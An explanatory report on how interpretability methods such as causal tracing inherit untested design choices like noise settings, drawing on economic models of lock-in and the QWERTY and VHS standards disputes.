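# Path dependence in interpretability research: how methods inherit untested design choices

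## What it means for a research method to depend on its past

Interpretability researchers try to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings. A network processes its input in layers, and each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, that later layers use. Programmers don't decide what any activation stands for, because training sets the network's internal rules automatically. Researchers therefore need methods for finding out which activations matter to a behaviour and what information they carry.

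Researchers who build an interpretability method make many design choices, such as how to measure an effect, what default values to use, and which model to test the method on. These choices could have been different, but researchers who adopt the method later tend to keep most of them. Economists use the term path dependence when earlier events, including small ones, shape later outcomes, and they have argued about it mostly over technical standards such as the layout of typewriter keys. Research methods could be path dependent too. If they are, some of the field's findings about neural networks may depend as much on an early setting as on the networks.

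### A noise setting and its descendants

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried to find where a language model stores a fact such as the location of the Space Needle. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on one sentence. In the first run, the model receives "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle", and the researchers record every activation. The model represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a list of numbers called an embedding. In the second run, the researchers add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" to obscure the subject. The third run keeps the noise but restores a single activation from the first. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that activation helped to carry information about the fact. Let P\*(o) be the probability of the right answer o in the noisy run, and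 P\*,h(o) its probability once activation h is restored. The effect of h is P\*,h(o) − P\*(o), averaged over many facts.

Meng and colleagues drew the noise from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with three times the standard deviation of the model's embeddings, and repeated each run with ten different draws. They give the factor of three in a footnote and an appendix. They say they used large noise because, with much less of it, the damaged run differs too little from the clean one to measure what a restored activation does.

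Other researchers then adopted the noise setting. *Causal Tracing (ROME)* (Arora, 2023), a tutorial for the Stanford software library pyvene, hard-codes the noise level as 0.13462981581687927, so anyone who runs the tutorial uses that value without having to choose it. The value is specific to GPT-2 XL, the model that the tutorial uses. Meng and colleagues used 0.03 and 0.025 for two other models, to match the size of those models' embeddings. A user who loads a different model without changing that line therefore applies noise that was not scaled to that model's embeddings.

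In *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*, Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023) extended the use of noise from text to images. They studied BLIP, a model that answers questions about images, and wrote that their implementation follows Meng and colleagues most closely. But they multiplied the image embeddings by noise, whereas Meng and colleagues added it, and they chose the noise strength after trying values from 0.1 to 30. They acknowledged that the role of the noise factor "is unclear".

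Researchers were still using the original factor of three in 2026. It appears in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026), on the depth of language models, and in *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), on how models judge their sources. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, applied it to models that fill in blanks instead of writing from left to right. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, applied it to models that send each token through a few of many specialised sub-networks. Researchers have kept the factor more consistently than the quantity it multiplies. Meng and colleagues measured the standard deviation over tokens sampled from a body of text, Park and Jo over the tokens of subjects only, and Lu and colleagues over the model's whole embedding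 table. *Trust, but Don't Verify* also keeps the original ten draws, while Lu and colleagues use one per fact.

An inherited choice is a design choice that researchers take from an earlier method instead of making it afresh. A method lineage is a chain of methods that each extend, adapt or replace an earlier one. Lineages can split, as when *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2024) dropped the noise and used pairs of images that differ in one respect, such as a puppy lying on grass and a goat lying on grass. Palit, one of the researchers who had brought noise to images a year earlier, co-wrote the paper.

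It is harder to say how far the rest of the field has moved away from noise. A practical guide, *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), reports that noise "has not been used much recently". Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, use image and text pairs too, yet still call Gaussian noise "the usual corruption in causal tracing". Both descriptions may be right. The guide covers a whole family of techniques, including causal tracing, where the use of noise began, and noise could have become rare across the family while remaining common in causal tracing.

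### The main methods

That family is activation patching, which replaces some of a network's activations with others to see how the output changes. Researchers can produce the damaged run by adding noise, but the common alternative is to swap in a similar word. Zhang and Nanda (2023) illustrate this in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* by changing "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "The Colosseum is in". By patching many components in turn, researchers can assemble a circuit, a set of components said to carry out one behaviour together. Ablation is a closely related method that removes a component's contribution by replacing its activation, for example with zero or an average.

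Probing is an older method in which researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from a layer's activations, such as whether a word is a noun. If the probe predicts well, the information is present in that layer, but the network may not use it. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) date the heyday of probing to 2016–2019.

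The logit lens needs no training. A network's last step converts its final activations into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. The logit lens applies that last step to activations from a middle layer, which gives a rough reading of what the network would predict if it stopped there.

In steering, researchers try to change a network's behaviour by adding a fixed list of numbers to its activations while it runs, then check whether the output shifts. They often compute the list by taking two sets of inputs, such as safe and unsafe requests, and subtracting the average activations for one set from the average for the other.

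A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one. It learns a large dictionary of patterns d₁, d₂, d₃, … and rewrites each activation x as an approximate sum x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …, in which nearly all the weights f are zero. Researchers hope that each pattern corresponds to something a person can name. Barez and colleagues point out that the idea builds on decades of work on sparse coding, so its lineage began well before language models.

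A model organism, in this field, is a model that researchers train to have a known behaviour, such as giving false answers whenever a certain phrase appears. Researchers use it to test other methods because they already know what there is to find. How they trained the model to have the behaviour is also a design choice, and later studies can inherit that choice when they reuse the model.

### Four separate claims

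Saying that a field is stuck with a bad habit involves four claims: researchers inherited a design choice, nobody tested it, it changes results, and it persists even though a better option is known and practical. People often conflate these claims and can easily treat evidence for one as evidence for all four.

Citations, shared code and explicit statements can all show that a method inherited a design choice. Park and Jo say so directly about the settings for one part of their work: "we inherit the hyperparameters of their architectural sibling without retuning". Most papers are less explicit. Matching settings in two papers don't prove copying, since two groups can choose the same round number independently, but a matching constant with seventeen decimal places is stronger evidence. Tracing inheritance also requires deciding where the chain starts. Meng and colleagues credit Vig and colleagues,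 who applied the same style of causal analysis to language models in 2020, and Zhang and Nanda trace the word swap to that same work. Meng and colleagues' use of noise in 2022 was therefore a new choice, which only later work could inherit.

The claim that nobody tested a design choice is easy to overstate. Meng and colleagues tested their corruption rule with smaller noise, noise from a uniform distribution, noise shaped to match the statistics of real embeddings, and noise on one extra token, but they did not try swapping in another real name. Four years later, Lu and colleagues varied the noise from one to four times the spread, which tested how much noise to use but not whether to use it. For these two papers, then, the claim holds only for the comparison between noise and a name swap. Anyone who makes the claim has to name the alternative that went untested and the models on which it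 went untested, because a test on GPT-2 XL does not automatically cover a model of another design.

Only an experiment can show whether an inherited choice changes results. The experiment needed is a re-test, which varies that choice and holds the rest of the method fixed. Zhang and Nanda worry that noise gives the model input unlike anything in its training, so its internal parts may stop working normally. That is a good reason to run a re-test, but it doesn't predict the result. A re-test may change the size of an effect without changing the conclusion, as when the effect shrinks by half but still peaks in the same layer. If the peak vanishes, however, a claim about where the model stores facts loses its support.

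The fourth claim needs the most evidence. It requires a standard for judging which option is better, a date by which people knew of the better option, an estimate of how much work switching takes, and signs that researchers kept the old choice anyway. Since 2023, Zhang and Nanda have advised swapping words "whenever possible" and using noise only where no suitable swap exists. But swaps take more work, because each needs a partner sentence with the same number of tokens and a different answer, whereas noise can be applied to any sentence automatically. Zhang and Nanda put together 145 pairs of factual prompts for their comparison, and Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues had two annotators check every image and request in theirs. The option seems to have arrived later for images. Golovanevsky and colleagues present their image pairs as the first visual counterpart to the word swap, which would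 mean that Palit and colleagues had no established alternative in 2023. Whether a paper's use of the same setting is defensible can therefore depend on the task and the year.

Lock-in is a state in which people keep choosing an option because others adopted it before, whatever its merit. It does harm only when the choice is inherited and untested, it distorts results, and a better option is known and worth switching to. If the choice was not inherited, its faults have nothing to do with the past. An inherited, untested choice that makes no difference to results is a harmless convention, like driving on the left. If it distorts results but nobody knows of a better option, the field has an open problem. If a better option is known but switching would take more effort than it is worth, keeping the current choice is sensible.

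A researcher can only show that a choice changes results by testing it, so the second and third claims can both be shown only if the test comes after people adopt the choice. In the harmful case, people adopt a choice without testing it, a later test shows that it matters, and they keep using it anyway. Until someone runs that test, a critic can say only that harm is possible.

### Choices in a method and assumptions behind an agenda

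This applies most easily to settings, metrics and test models. A research agenda is broader, combining several methods towards a shared goal under shared assumptions about how networks operate. Barez and colleagues distinguish six such orientations in interpretability by their goals, assumptions and trade-offs. In one, the goal is a complete account of a network's mechanisms. In another, which they call pragmatic, researchers judge methods by whether they help on tasks that stand in for real safety problems.

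Many methods, including linear probes, steering and sparse autoencoders, assume the linear representation hypothesis, which Barez and colleagues list among the field's core hypotheses. According to this hypothesis, networks store concepts as directions. A list of a thousand activations marks a point in a thousand-dimensional space. One direction in that space would represent politeness, for example, and the further along it the point lay, the more politeness the network would be representing.

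Re-testing the noise setting requires changing one line of code. No similar experiment exists for the directions hypothesis, because little of the method would remain without it. Success is also weak evidence for the hypothesis, because a linear probe can only find directions. Finding one does not rule out that the network also stores the concept in some other form. When such a method fails, its users can always blame the settings before they blame the hypothesis. It is also not obvious what the better option would be, and without one there is no basis for the fourth claim. The assumption could still be correct, but these problems make a charge of lock-in much harder to prove or refute against an agenda than against a default value.

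Some inherited design choices began as hypotheses about networks. Meng and colleagues proposed that models recall facts in the feed-forward blocks of the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. Later methods for editing facts adopted that location as the place to intervene. This choice can be tested directly. Before relying on the location in a new kind of model, Park and Jo traced facts again, compared the results with those of two other techniques, and separately measured where edits work best.

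### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Formal models of how a community settles on one option can show that lock-in is possible and under what conditions, for instance when an option becomes more attractive as more people adopt it, but they can't show that any actual field is locked in. Participants in the long dispute over the QWERTY keyboard argued about what a critic must demonstrate before calling a surviving standard a mistake. Two of them, Liebowitz and Margolis, grade path dependence by whether anyone could have avoided the error. Citation studies help support claims of inheritance by tracing who took what from whom, though a bare citation looks the same whether a paper copies a method or mentions it in passing.

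Only re-tests can show that a choice changes results. By comparing the old option with a new one, they also provide half of the evidence for the fourth claim. The other half concerns researchers' motives and the difficulty of switching, which experiments on networks do not reveal. The best available evidence on these comes from research groups that have described why they left a method and how hard it was to leave. These accounts are a skewed sample, because groups that never considered leaving don't write them.

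## Formal models of how a community settles on one option

Some products become more attractive as more people adopt them, which economists call increasing returns. When two such products compete, one often takes the whole market, but for a long time economists could not say which. Alfred Marshall concluded that the market would go to "whichever firm first gets a good start". Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, modeled that start as a run of chance events. The published version is Arthur (1989), *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, and much of the later work on lock-in builds on it.

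### Arthur's model

Adopters arrive one at a time, and each picks option A or option B and keeps it. Half are type R, who prefer A, and half are type S, who prefer B. The payoff from each option also depends on how many people have already chosen it, nA for A and nB for B. Type R gets aR + r·nA from A and bR + r·nB from B, where aR is larger than bR. Type S gets aS + s·nA from A and bS + s·nB from B, where bS is larger than aS. Everyone knows the current payoffs and picks the option with the larger one. The only random element is the order in which the two types arrive.

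Suppose that type R prefers A by 4.25, type S prefers B by 2.25, and each earlier adopter adds 0.5. The payoffs are then:

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | 4.25 + 0.5·nA | 0.5·nB |
| Type S | 0.5·nA | 2.25 + 0.5·nB |

Let d be A's lead, nA − nB. At first every R chooses A and every S chooses B, so each arrival moves d up or down by one with equal probability, making d a random walk. Type S switches to A once 0.5·d exceeds 2.25, and since leads are whole numbers, that happens when A leads by 5. Type R switches to B once B's lead exceeds 8.5, which happens at d = −9. Once d reaches either value, all newcomers choose the leader and its lead grows with each of them. These two values are called absorbing barriers, and the walk eventually reaches one of them with probability one.

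Let P(x) be the probability that A wins when its lead is x. The next arrival moves the lead to x + 1 or x − 1 with equal probability, so P(x) = ½P(x + 1) + ½P(x − 1). Each value is halfway between its neighbours, so P rises in equal steps from one barrier to the other. It is 0 at −9, where B has won, and 1 at +5, where A has won. The barriers are 14 steps apart, so P(x) = (x + 9)/14. If nR is the lower barrier and nS the upper one, the general formula is P(x) = (x − nR)/(nS − nR). The online appendix *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives a different formula, which swaps the two outcomes for this case, so that A's chances would fall as its lead grew.

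A wins with probability 9/14 (64%) from an even start and 12/14 (86%) from a lead of three, so three early arrivals of type R raise its chance of winning by 21 percentage points. A is the better option on average, because type R's preference for A is 2 points stronger than type S's preference for B. Yet the community settles on B in 36% of runs from an even start, even though every adopter chose correctly given the payoffs at the time.

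Chance has this much influence only because the two types are equally common. If 60% of arrivals were type R, B's probability would be about 2%, by the corresponding formula for a biased coin.

The outcome also becomes harder to reverse over time. When A's lead has just reached 5, a bonus of slightly more than 0.25 would bring the next type S adopter back to B. At a lead of 100, the bonus would have to exceed 47.75. Arthur concluded that a small subsidy does not help an option that has lost, and that one large enough to help drives out the winner. Correction is easiest at the beginning, when people have the least experience of either option.

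The community can do even worse when everyone has the same preferences. Puffert, an economic historian, reproduces a second example of Arthur's in which A is worth 10 to its first adopter and 1 more after every ten adoptions, while B is worth 4 to its first adopter and 3 more after every ten. The first adopter chooses A, and so does everyone after that. After ninety adoptions A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31. The economists Liebowitz and Margolis objected that an owner of B could sell it below cost at first and recover the money later. Research methods seldom have an owner who could profit that way, although a laboratory that gives away well-documented tools does something similar.

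All these results depend on adoption continuing to add value. Arthur noted that if the benefits level off, both options can survive. In the worked example, if earlier adopters could add at most 2 points in total, even type S would never have a reason to switch. In *Rethinking Lock-in and Locking*, Roedenbeck and Nothnagel (2008) replaced the two types with adopters whose preferences follow a bell curve, and turned the returns off at various points in their simulations. They concluded that there is no lock-in without further returns to stabilise it.

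### Increasing returns and path dependence

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, gave three conditions that can lock in a standard and used them to explain why the QWERTY keyboard layout survived. Puffert illustrates the same conditions with railway gauge, the distance between the rails. The engineer George Stephenson had used a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches on coal tramways near Newcastle, and he kept it for his railways without working out which gauge would be best. More than half of the world's railway routes still use it, though most engineers have favoured a broader gauge.

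One of David's three conditions is technical interrelatedness, which means that the parts of a system have to fit each other. Wheels must fit track, so a railway that replaces worn parts a few at a time has to keep the old gauge. Another is increasing returns, as when a line is worth more because its trains can run on its neighbours' track. The third is quasi-irreversible investment in durable equipment or in skills that take time to learn. Interrelatedness makes gradual change impractical, and increasing returns mean that nobody wants to change alone. A railway that wants to change must persuade its neighbours as well as pay for new track.

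Increasing returns are prominent in these accounts, but Page (2005), in *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence*, argues that they neither imply path dependence nor are required for it. Arthur's second example has increasing returns without path dependence, because A wins whatever order people arrive in. Path dependence can also arise without increasing returns, when limits on money, space or time force people to give up one thing for another. For example, a laboratory that spends its year's computing budget on sparse autoencoders for one model cannot spend it on another model. Its next projects will probably use those autoencoders, so its choices depend on its past even if nobody else's choices affect it.

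Page also distinguishes two ways in which the past can matter. A process is outcome dependent if what happens next depends on what came before, and equilibrium dependent if the long-run result also depends on it. Arthur's model with diminishing returns is only outcome dependent. Newcomers choose B when A gets too far ahead, so in the long run each option gets half of the market whatever happened early on. Researchers who used Meng and colleagues' noise factor in 2026 made a choice that depended on one made in 2022, which establishes outcome dependence. This does not establish equilibrium dependence, because the field might have arrived at the same factor from another starting point, or might eventually drop it.

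Page reserves the term path dependence for processes in which the order of past outcomes matters, and calls a process "phat dependent" if only the set of outcomes matters. Arthur's model is hard to classify by this standard. The order in which adopters arrive matters. With nine adopters of each type, A wins if five of type R come first, and B wins if all nine of type S do. But the order of past adoptions does not affect a newcomer's choice, which depends only on how many have adopted each option. This report uses the broader definition, which covers both kinds of process.

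### Options of unknown merit

Arthur's adopters know exactly how much they will benefit from each option, whereas researchers have to find out by trying a method. Their trials also improve the method, since users fix errors and learn which settings work. Cowan's thesis, *Backing the Wrong Horse*, is closer to their situation. It models a central authority that uses one technology in each period. Each use improves that technology, and the authority has to weigh the immediate benefit of a choice against what it can learn for later.

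Such a planner can settle on the worse option. Suppose that technology A yields 10 and technology B would yield 12, but one unlucky trial has lowered the planner's estimate of B to 9, so the planner returns to A. If each use raises a technology's yield by 0.5, A yields 12 after four more uses, and another trial of B then means giving up an expected 3 points instead of 1. Four uses of B would have raised its yield to 14. The planner never ignored evidence, but the longer it uses A, the less worthwhile another trial of B seems.

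Cowan found that central control is better than a free market at maximising the expected value of the whole sequence of choices. Even so, one technology eventually takes the entire market, and the central authority cannot rule out that it is the inferior one. Simulations supported the conjectures that when technologies improve more with use, the market locks in sooner and is more likely to lock in an inferior option. This is a concern for interpretability because rapid improvement through use normally counts in a method's favour. A mature tool can outperform a neglected rival partly because people have worked on it for longer, so a comparison between them measures accumulated effort as well as the underlying ideas.

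### Scientists who share results

A research field has no central authority, and its members learn from each other's published results. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, the philosopher Zollman examines whether researchers learn more reliably when everyone sees all the results. He begins with four medical researchers who can use an old treatment or a new one. They already understand the old treatment well, so they can learn which is better only by working on the new one.

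Four researchers give probabilities of 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66 that the new treatment is superior. Each uses the treatment they think is better, so only the last two try the new one. It is superior, but both get a mildly discouraging result, which has probability 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. Each such result multiplies the odds in favour of the new treatment by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. When all four hear both results, their probabilities fall to about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. Nobody now thinks the new treatment is better, so nobody tries it again or gets the evidence that could correct the mistake. Both results are discouraging 16% of the time. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her probability would have been about 0.56 and she would have kept using the new treatment.

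Zollman then simulated communities that differed in who saw whose results. In a cycle, each scientist sees only two neighbours' results, while in a complete network everyone sees all of them. Cycles reached the right answer more often than complete networks, but more slowly. Among all possible networks of six scientists, those with fewer links tended to be more reliable, because a run of unlucky results spreads less widely. When only one scientist was still using the better option, the chance that nobody would use it in the next round was almost three times as high in a complete network as in the most reliable sparse one.

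Zollman wrote that this ranking of networks held at any setting of the model. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017, *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*) reran the simulations with a much wider range of settings and found that the advantage of sparse networks disappeared for most of them. Zollman had made the problem very hard, with success rates of 50% for the old option and 50.1% for the new one. With ten scientists, each making 1,000 trials per round, the advantage fell below two percentage points when the new option's rate was 51% and disappeared at 52.5%. Larger communities also gained less from sparse networks. With a hundred scientists and the original success rates, the complete network reached the right answer in 99.12% of runs and took 20 rounds on average, while the cycle reached it in 100% of runs but took 1,977 rounds on average.

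Limited sharing therefore helps only when the options are hard to tell apart, the community is small and each round brings little data. In a review, *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman (2025) cites this work and agrees that variety of opinion or behaviour has little value when problems are easy. He also reports laboratory experiments on group problem-solving in which limiting what members knew about each other's attempts sometimes improved the group's performance.

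Where interpretability belongs in this range is unclear. The field has far more than ten researchers, but what matters is how many of them test a particular choice, and for many settings that may be one or two groups with a few hundred prompts. A choice between two metrics that usually agree is also a hard problem in the model's sense. Other alternatives differ so much that a single careful comparison would be enough to decide between them. Rosenstock and colleagues caution that nobody has a good sense of which real communities match which model.

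They also point out that withholding results is an odd remedy for a shortage of evidence. It works better if some researchers continue to explore an option after early disappointment, or if everyone needs more data before accepting or rejecting it. But Zollman notes that exploration is a kind of public good, because whoever tries the less promising option accepts a likely worse outcome, while the whole group benefits from the result. Researchers left to their own incentives may therefore explore too little.

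In *Cooperation, Creativity and Closure*, a later model by David, a scientific community can settle a question only if its members are open enough with each other, but which answer it settles on is still path dependent.

### Applying the models to interpretability

In interpretability, the adopter is a researcher starting a project, and the options are whole methods or the settings within them. Increasing returns have several plausible sources, the simplest of which is shared code. Each user of a library may report errors or add support for another model, and the next user gets these improvements along with the library's default values. The hard-coded noise level in the pyvene tutorial is one setting that can spread this way.

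Pre-trained sparse autoencoders are closer to David's railways. Training one takes computing time, but once a group releases it, others can use it without training their own. It works only with activations of the kind it was trained on, usually from one layer of one model. If other researchers then label its dictionary or build a circuit from its patterns, their work applies only to that autoencoder, just as wheels fit only one gauge of track. A project that switches to a different autoencoder has to redo this work or do without it.

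Common test models have a similar effect, because each paper on GPT-2 gives the next one more findings to compare with. Reviewers may also contribute, because they know what a normal result looks like for a method they have used, while authors introducing an unfamiliar method have to justify it at length. Expertise of this kind is a quasi-irreversible investment that can outlast any particular piece of software.

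Hooker (2020) introduced the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Hooker argues that this can delay progress by making good ideas look like failures, and that specialised chips make it increasingly costly to try anything unusual. In Arthur's terms, good hardware fit is part of the initial preference, aR or bS, because it helps the first user as much as the hundredth. It leads to increasing returns only if engineers then design chips or software around whatever is already popular. A method can therefore win the hardware lottery without any lock-in among researchers, and would lose its advantage if the hardware changed.

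Lock-in also requires the benefit of following others to outweigh the reasons for doing something else. In the worked example, that benefit must exceed 2.25 points before anyone changes sides. Few researchers have strong views about a noise factor, so a little convenience is enough to make them accept the default. They are more likely to have firm opinions about whether to use probes or sparse autoencoders, and only much larger benefits would override those.

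Rewards for originality should widen this difference. A researcher can gain more credit from a new method than from another application of an old one, so popularity makes a method less attractive in at least one respect. Zollman mentions a related argument, by Kitcher and Strevens, that rewarding whoever succeeds first encourages a useful spread of effort in science. If this effect is strong enough, whole methods have diminishing returns, and Arthur's model then predicts that several will coexist. But hardly anyone gains credit for a new default value, so lock-in is more plausible for small settings, which are also easier to overlook, than for methods.

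The models also fit research badly because Arthur's adopters must pick one option, while a researcher can use two methods at once. Zhang and Nanda ran noise and word swaps side by side, and Park and Jo compared causal tracing with two other techniques. If some newcomers always use both options, one can still build up a decisive lead, but the other stays in use and researchers keep getting evidence about it. Zollman's four researchers lacked that continuing evidence. However, running both methods takes more work, and researchers who use interpretability to answer some other question have little reason to do it.

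Researchers can also change their minds between projects, as Palit did when moving from noise to pairs of images within about a year. This protects a field from lock-in less than one might expect, because lock-in in Arthur's model works through newcomers, who have no past investment and can choose either option but still do best by joining the majority. Reversibility does let researchers switch together, for instance when a popular library changes its default and most of its users change with it.

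Research options also change over time. For example, the noise step in causal tracing changed as researchers adapted the method from text to images. A model with two fixed options cannot represent a method that gradually turns into the alternative, but a field may move away from a bad choice this way without anyone deciding to abandon it.

### What a shared convention is worth

Researchers who use the same test model and metric can compare their results directly, reuse each other's work and notice when a finding fails to replicate. Arthur's model represents this benefit as the 0.5 that each earlier adopter adds, and it is much larger than the difference between the options.

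In the worked example, if all of the first 100 adopters have chosen A, the next adopter gets 54.25 if they are type R and 50 if they are type S, an average of about 52. If everyone has chosen B, the average is about 51. If the community is evenly split and each type uses its favourite, the average is only about 28. Settling on the wrong convention therefore lowers the average by about 1 point, while having no convention lowers it by nearly 24. Even type S adopters, who dislike A, are much better off in a community that has settled on A than in a divided one.

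When both options gain equally from use, as in the example behind these figures, a field has good reason to tolerate an imperfect standard. In Arthur's second example, B improves three times as fast as A, so the loss from having chosen A grows with every adoption. An early comparison would not reveal this, because A starts out ahead.

Zollman's models leave out the benefit of a common convention, because how well an option works in them does not depend on how many others use it. They do show what a field gains by pooling evidence, and a shared metric makes pooling much easier. Researchers can agree on a metric and a set of test models while still using different methods. This makes their results comparable without narrowing the range of methods they explore.

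But these models also leave out the risk that a shared metric is flawed. The scientists in Zollman's model make independent errors, which tend to cancel out, so with enough data the community nearly always finds the better option. If every group uses the same flawed metric, it biases all their results in the same direction. More data then makes the community more confident in the wrong answer, and its results will agree until someone measures the same thing differently.

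## The QWERTY dispute and the proof that lock-in requires

The formal models show that a community can settle on the worse of two options even when every member chooses sensibly. Whether any real community has done so is a historical question, and economists have argued about how to answer it mainly through the example of the typewriter keyboard layout.

### How QWERTY became the standard

David begins with Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who filed for a patent on a typewriter in 1867. Each key swung a metal typebar up against the underside of the paper, where the typist could not see it. If a bar stuck there, every later keystroke printed the same letter again, and the typist did not find out until they lifted the carriage. Sholes spent six years rearranging the keys to make the bars clash less often. The arms maker Remington took over production in 1873 and made the final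 changes. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had at most about 5,000 QWERTY machines.

Rival designs soon removed the reason for the layout. Some had no typebars, and two successful ones came with a keyboard called the Ideal, whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of such machines began to offer QWERTY too. David attributes this to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and used Remington's keyboard from the start. Typists wanted to learn the layout that most offices had, and offices wanted machines that most typists could use. Manufacturers could change their keys cheaply but typists could not easily relearn, so manufacturers adopted the layout that typists already knew.

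David also argued that the wrong layout had won. August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented a rival layout in the 1930s, and David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s as showing that retraining typists on it paid for itself within ten days of full-time work. He concluded that competition had driven the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system", and that decentralised decisions had kept it there.

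### The evidence for a better keyboard

In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) re-examined the typing experiments and found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak. Puffert, who reviews the dispute, agrees that the dramatic claims for Dvorak rested on dubious experiments. The experiments that Liebowitz and Margolis preferred suggest that retraining could never pay for itself, and the ergonomic studies they cited put Dvorak's advantage at 2–6% at most. Puffert also cites an estimate of about 10% from the ergonomics expert Donald Norman.

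The size of the advantage determines how long it takes to make up the work lost to retraining. If a typist loses T days of work and then produces a fraction g more, the extra output makes up the loss after T/g days. With T at 20 days, an invented figure, that takes 200 working days for a 10% gain and 1,000 for a 2% gain. The Navy result looks doubtful by this measure. An Apple advertisement that David quotes promised typing 20–40% faster, and even a gain that large would make up the loss in ten days only if retraining took two to four days. Employers also had reason to hesitate because, as David points out, a retrained typist could take the new skill to another firm.

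Liebowitz and Margolis had a weaker case against David's history of how QWERTY won. They argued that manufacturers of other keyboards could have trained typists themselves, but Puffert notes that they gave no evidence that any manufacturer did so in the years that mattered. He therefore regards the early history as unsettled, though he accepts that the cost of switching today would exceed the benefit.

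Later work has questioned whether the layout was an accident. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, extends his earlier paper *Rerun the Tape of History and QWERTY Always Wins*. Neighbouring typebars were the most likely to jam, so Kay counted how often letters on neighbouring bars of an 1896 Remington occur together in *A Tale of Two Cities*. This happens 158 times with QWERTY, but would happen 5,099 times with Dvorak's layout and 9,649 times with the keys in alphabetical order. Kay infers that Sholes put letters side by side only if they rarely occur together in English, which made QWERTY nearly optimal for that machine. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, also treat the layout as deliberate, and connect it with the inventors' strategy for protecting their intellectual property.

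Kay's counts are good evidence that the layout wasn't arbitrary, but they don't show that QWERTY was still the best choice once typebars had stopped jamming. They are also compatible with QWERTY being a historical accident in David's sense. David (1999) explains in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* that even a rational, deliberate choice can be an accident if it rests on considerations unrelated to what later turns out to be at stake. Many inherited choices in interpretability could be accidents of this kind. For example, Meng and colleagues had a reason for using large noise on the models they studied in 2022, but that reason may not hold for the models researchers trace today.

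### Three degrees of path dependence

In a later paper, *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis divided path dependence into three degrees. They illustrated the degrees with VHS and Beta, which competed to become the standard format for home video recorders.

In first-degree path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. The victory of VHS over Betamax would be an example if the two formats were equally good and chance decided between them.

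In second-degree path dependence, the chosen option turns out to be inferior, but nobody could have known this at the time. VHS would be an example if Beta had later improved in ways that early buyers could not have foreseen.

In third-degree path dependence, the outcome is inferior and remediable, meaning that people have or had a feasible way to recognise and reach a better one but did not take it. For instance, most early buyers might have preferred Beta without realising that others did too. Or everyone today might know that switching to Beta would gain more than it cost, yet stay with VHS.

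Let V(a) be the present value of the net benefits of an action a over time. People who take action a₀ make a third-degree error if they already know of a feasible alternative a₁ with V(a₁) > V(a₀). If they learn this only later, the error is second-degree. The calculation must include the cost of organising the change. This requirement, which Liebowitz and Margolis take from the economist Oliver Williamson, rules out comparisons with an ideal that nobody could have reached.

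Only third-degree path dependence involves a failure, because in the first degree there was nothing better to choose and in the second people chose as well as their knowledge allowed. Liebowitz and Margolis complain that writers often support a third-degree claim with evidence that supports only the weaker ones. It is easy to show that the past influenced the present, and readers who accept that may also accept that the result was a mistake.

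The real history of VHS does not fit even the second degree. Sony launched Betamax in April 1975 with a cassette the size of a paperback, which held one hour of tape. JVC chose a larger cassette that held two hours, enough for a film. The VHS machines that RCA began selling in the summer of 1977 could record for four hours. Within months VHS was outselling Beta in the United States, although Sony had had that market almost to itself for nearly two years. By 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted VHS. Beta's reputation for a better picture also has little support. In four reviews, *Consumer Reports* preferred VHS twice and Beta once, and found no difference in the other.

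Buyers therefore left an early leader for a format that suited them better. Puffert cites research by Cusumano and colleagues showing that suppliers and distributors also increasingly backed VHS because they saw others doing so. So even where there is evidence that people copied each other, they may have copied the better option.

Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for harmful lock-in in the laboratory, where people chose between competing platforms. In sixty runs, the subjects never got stuck on the inferior platform, even when it had a substantial head start (quoted in Klein 2009, *More Evidence Against the QWERTY Effect*). Hossain and Morgan concluded that such lock-in is mainly a theoretical possibility and seldom a problem in real markets, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021). This is evidence that a head start alone is not enough to trap people. But the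 subjects could evidently tell within a session which platform served them better, whereas researchers may use a method for years without learning whether its results are right.

### David's reply

David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, objects that the three degrees misstate the concept because they grade outcomes by efficiency, whereas path dependence is a property of processes. He defines a process as path dependent if the long-run distribution of its outcomes depends on its own history, whether or not those outcomes are good. He adds that the first two degrees don't separate path-dependent processes from others. For example, a firm may keep an outdated machine until it wears out and then buy the best one available. Liebowitz and Margolis would count this as first-degree path dependence, but the old machine makes no difference in the long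 run.

David uses "lock-in" to mean entering a stable state that a system cannot leave without an outside shock. That state may be the best one available, so a field can be locked in to a good method.

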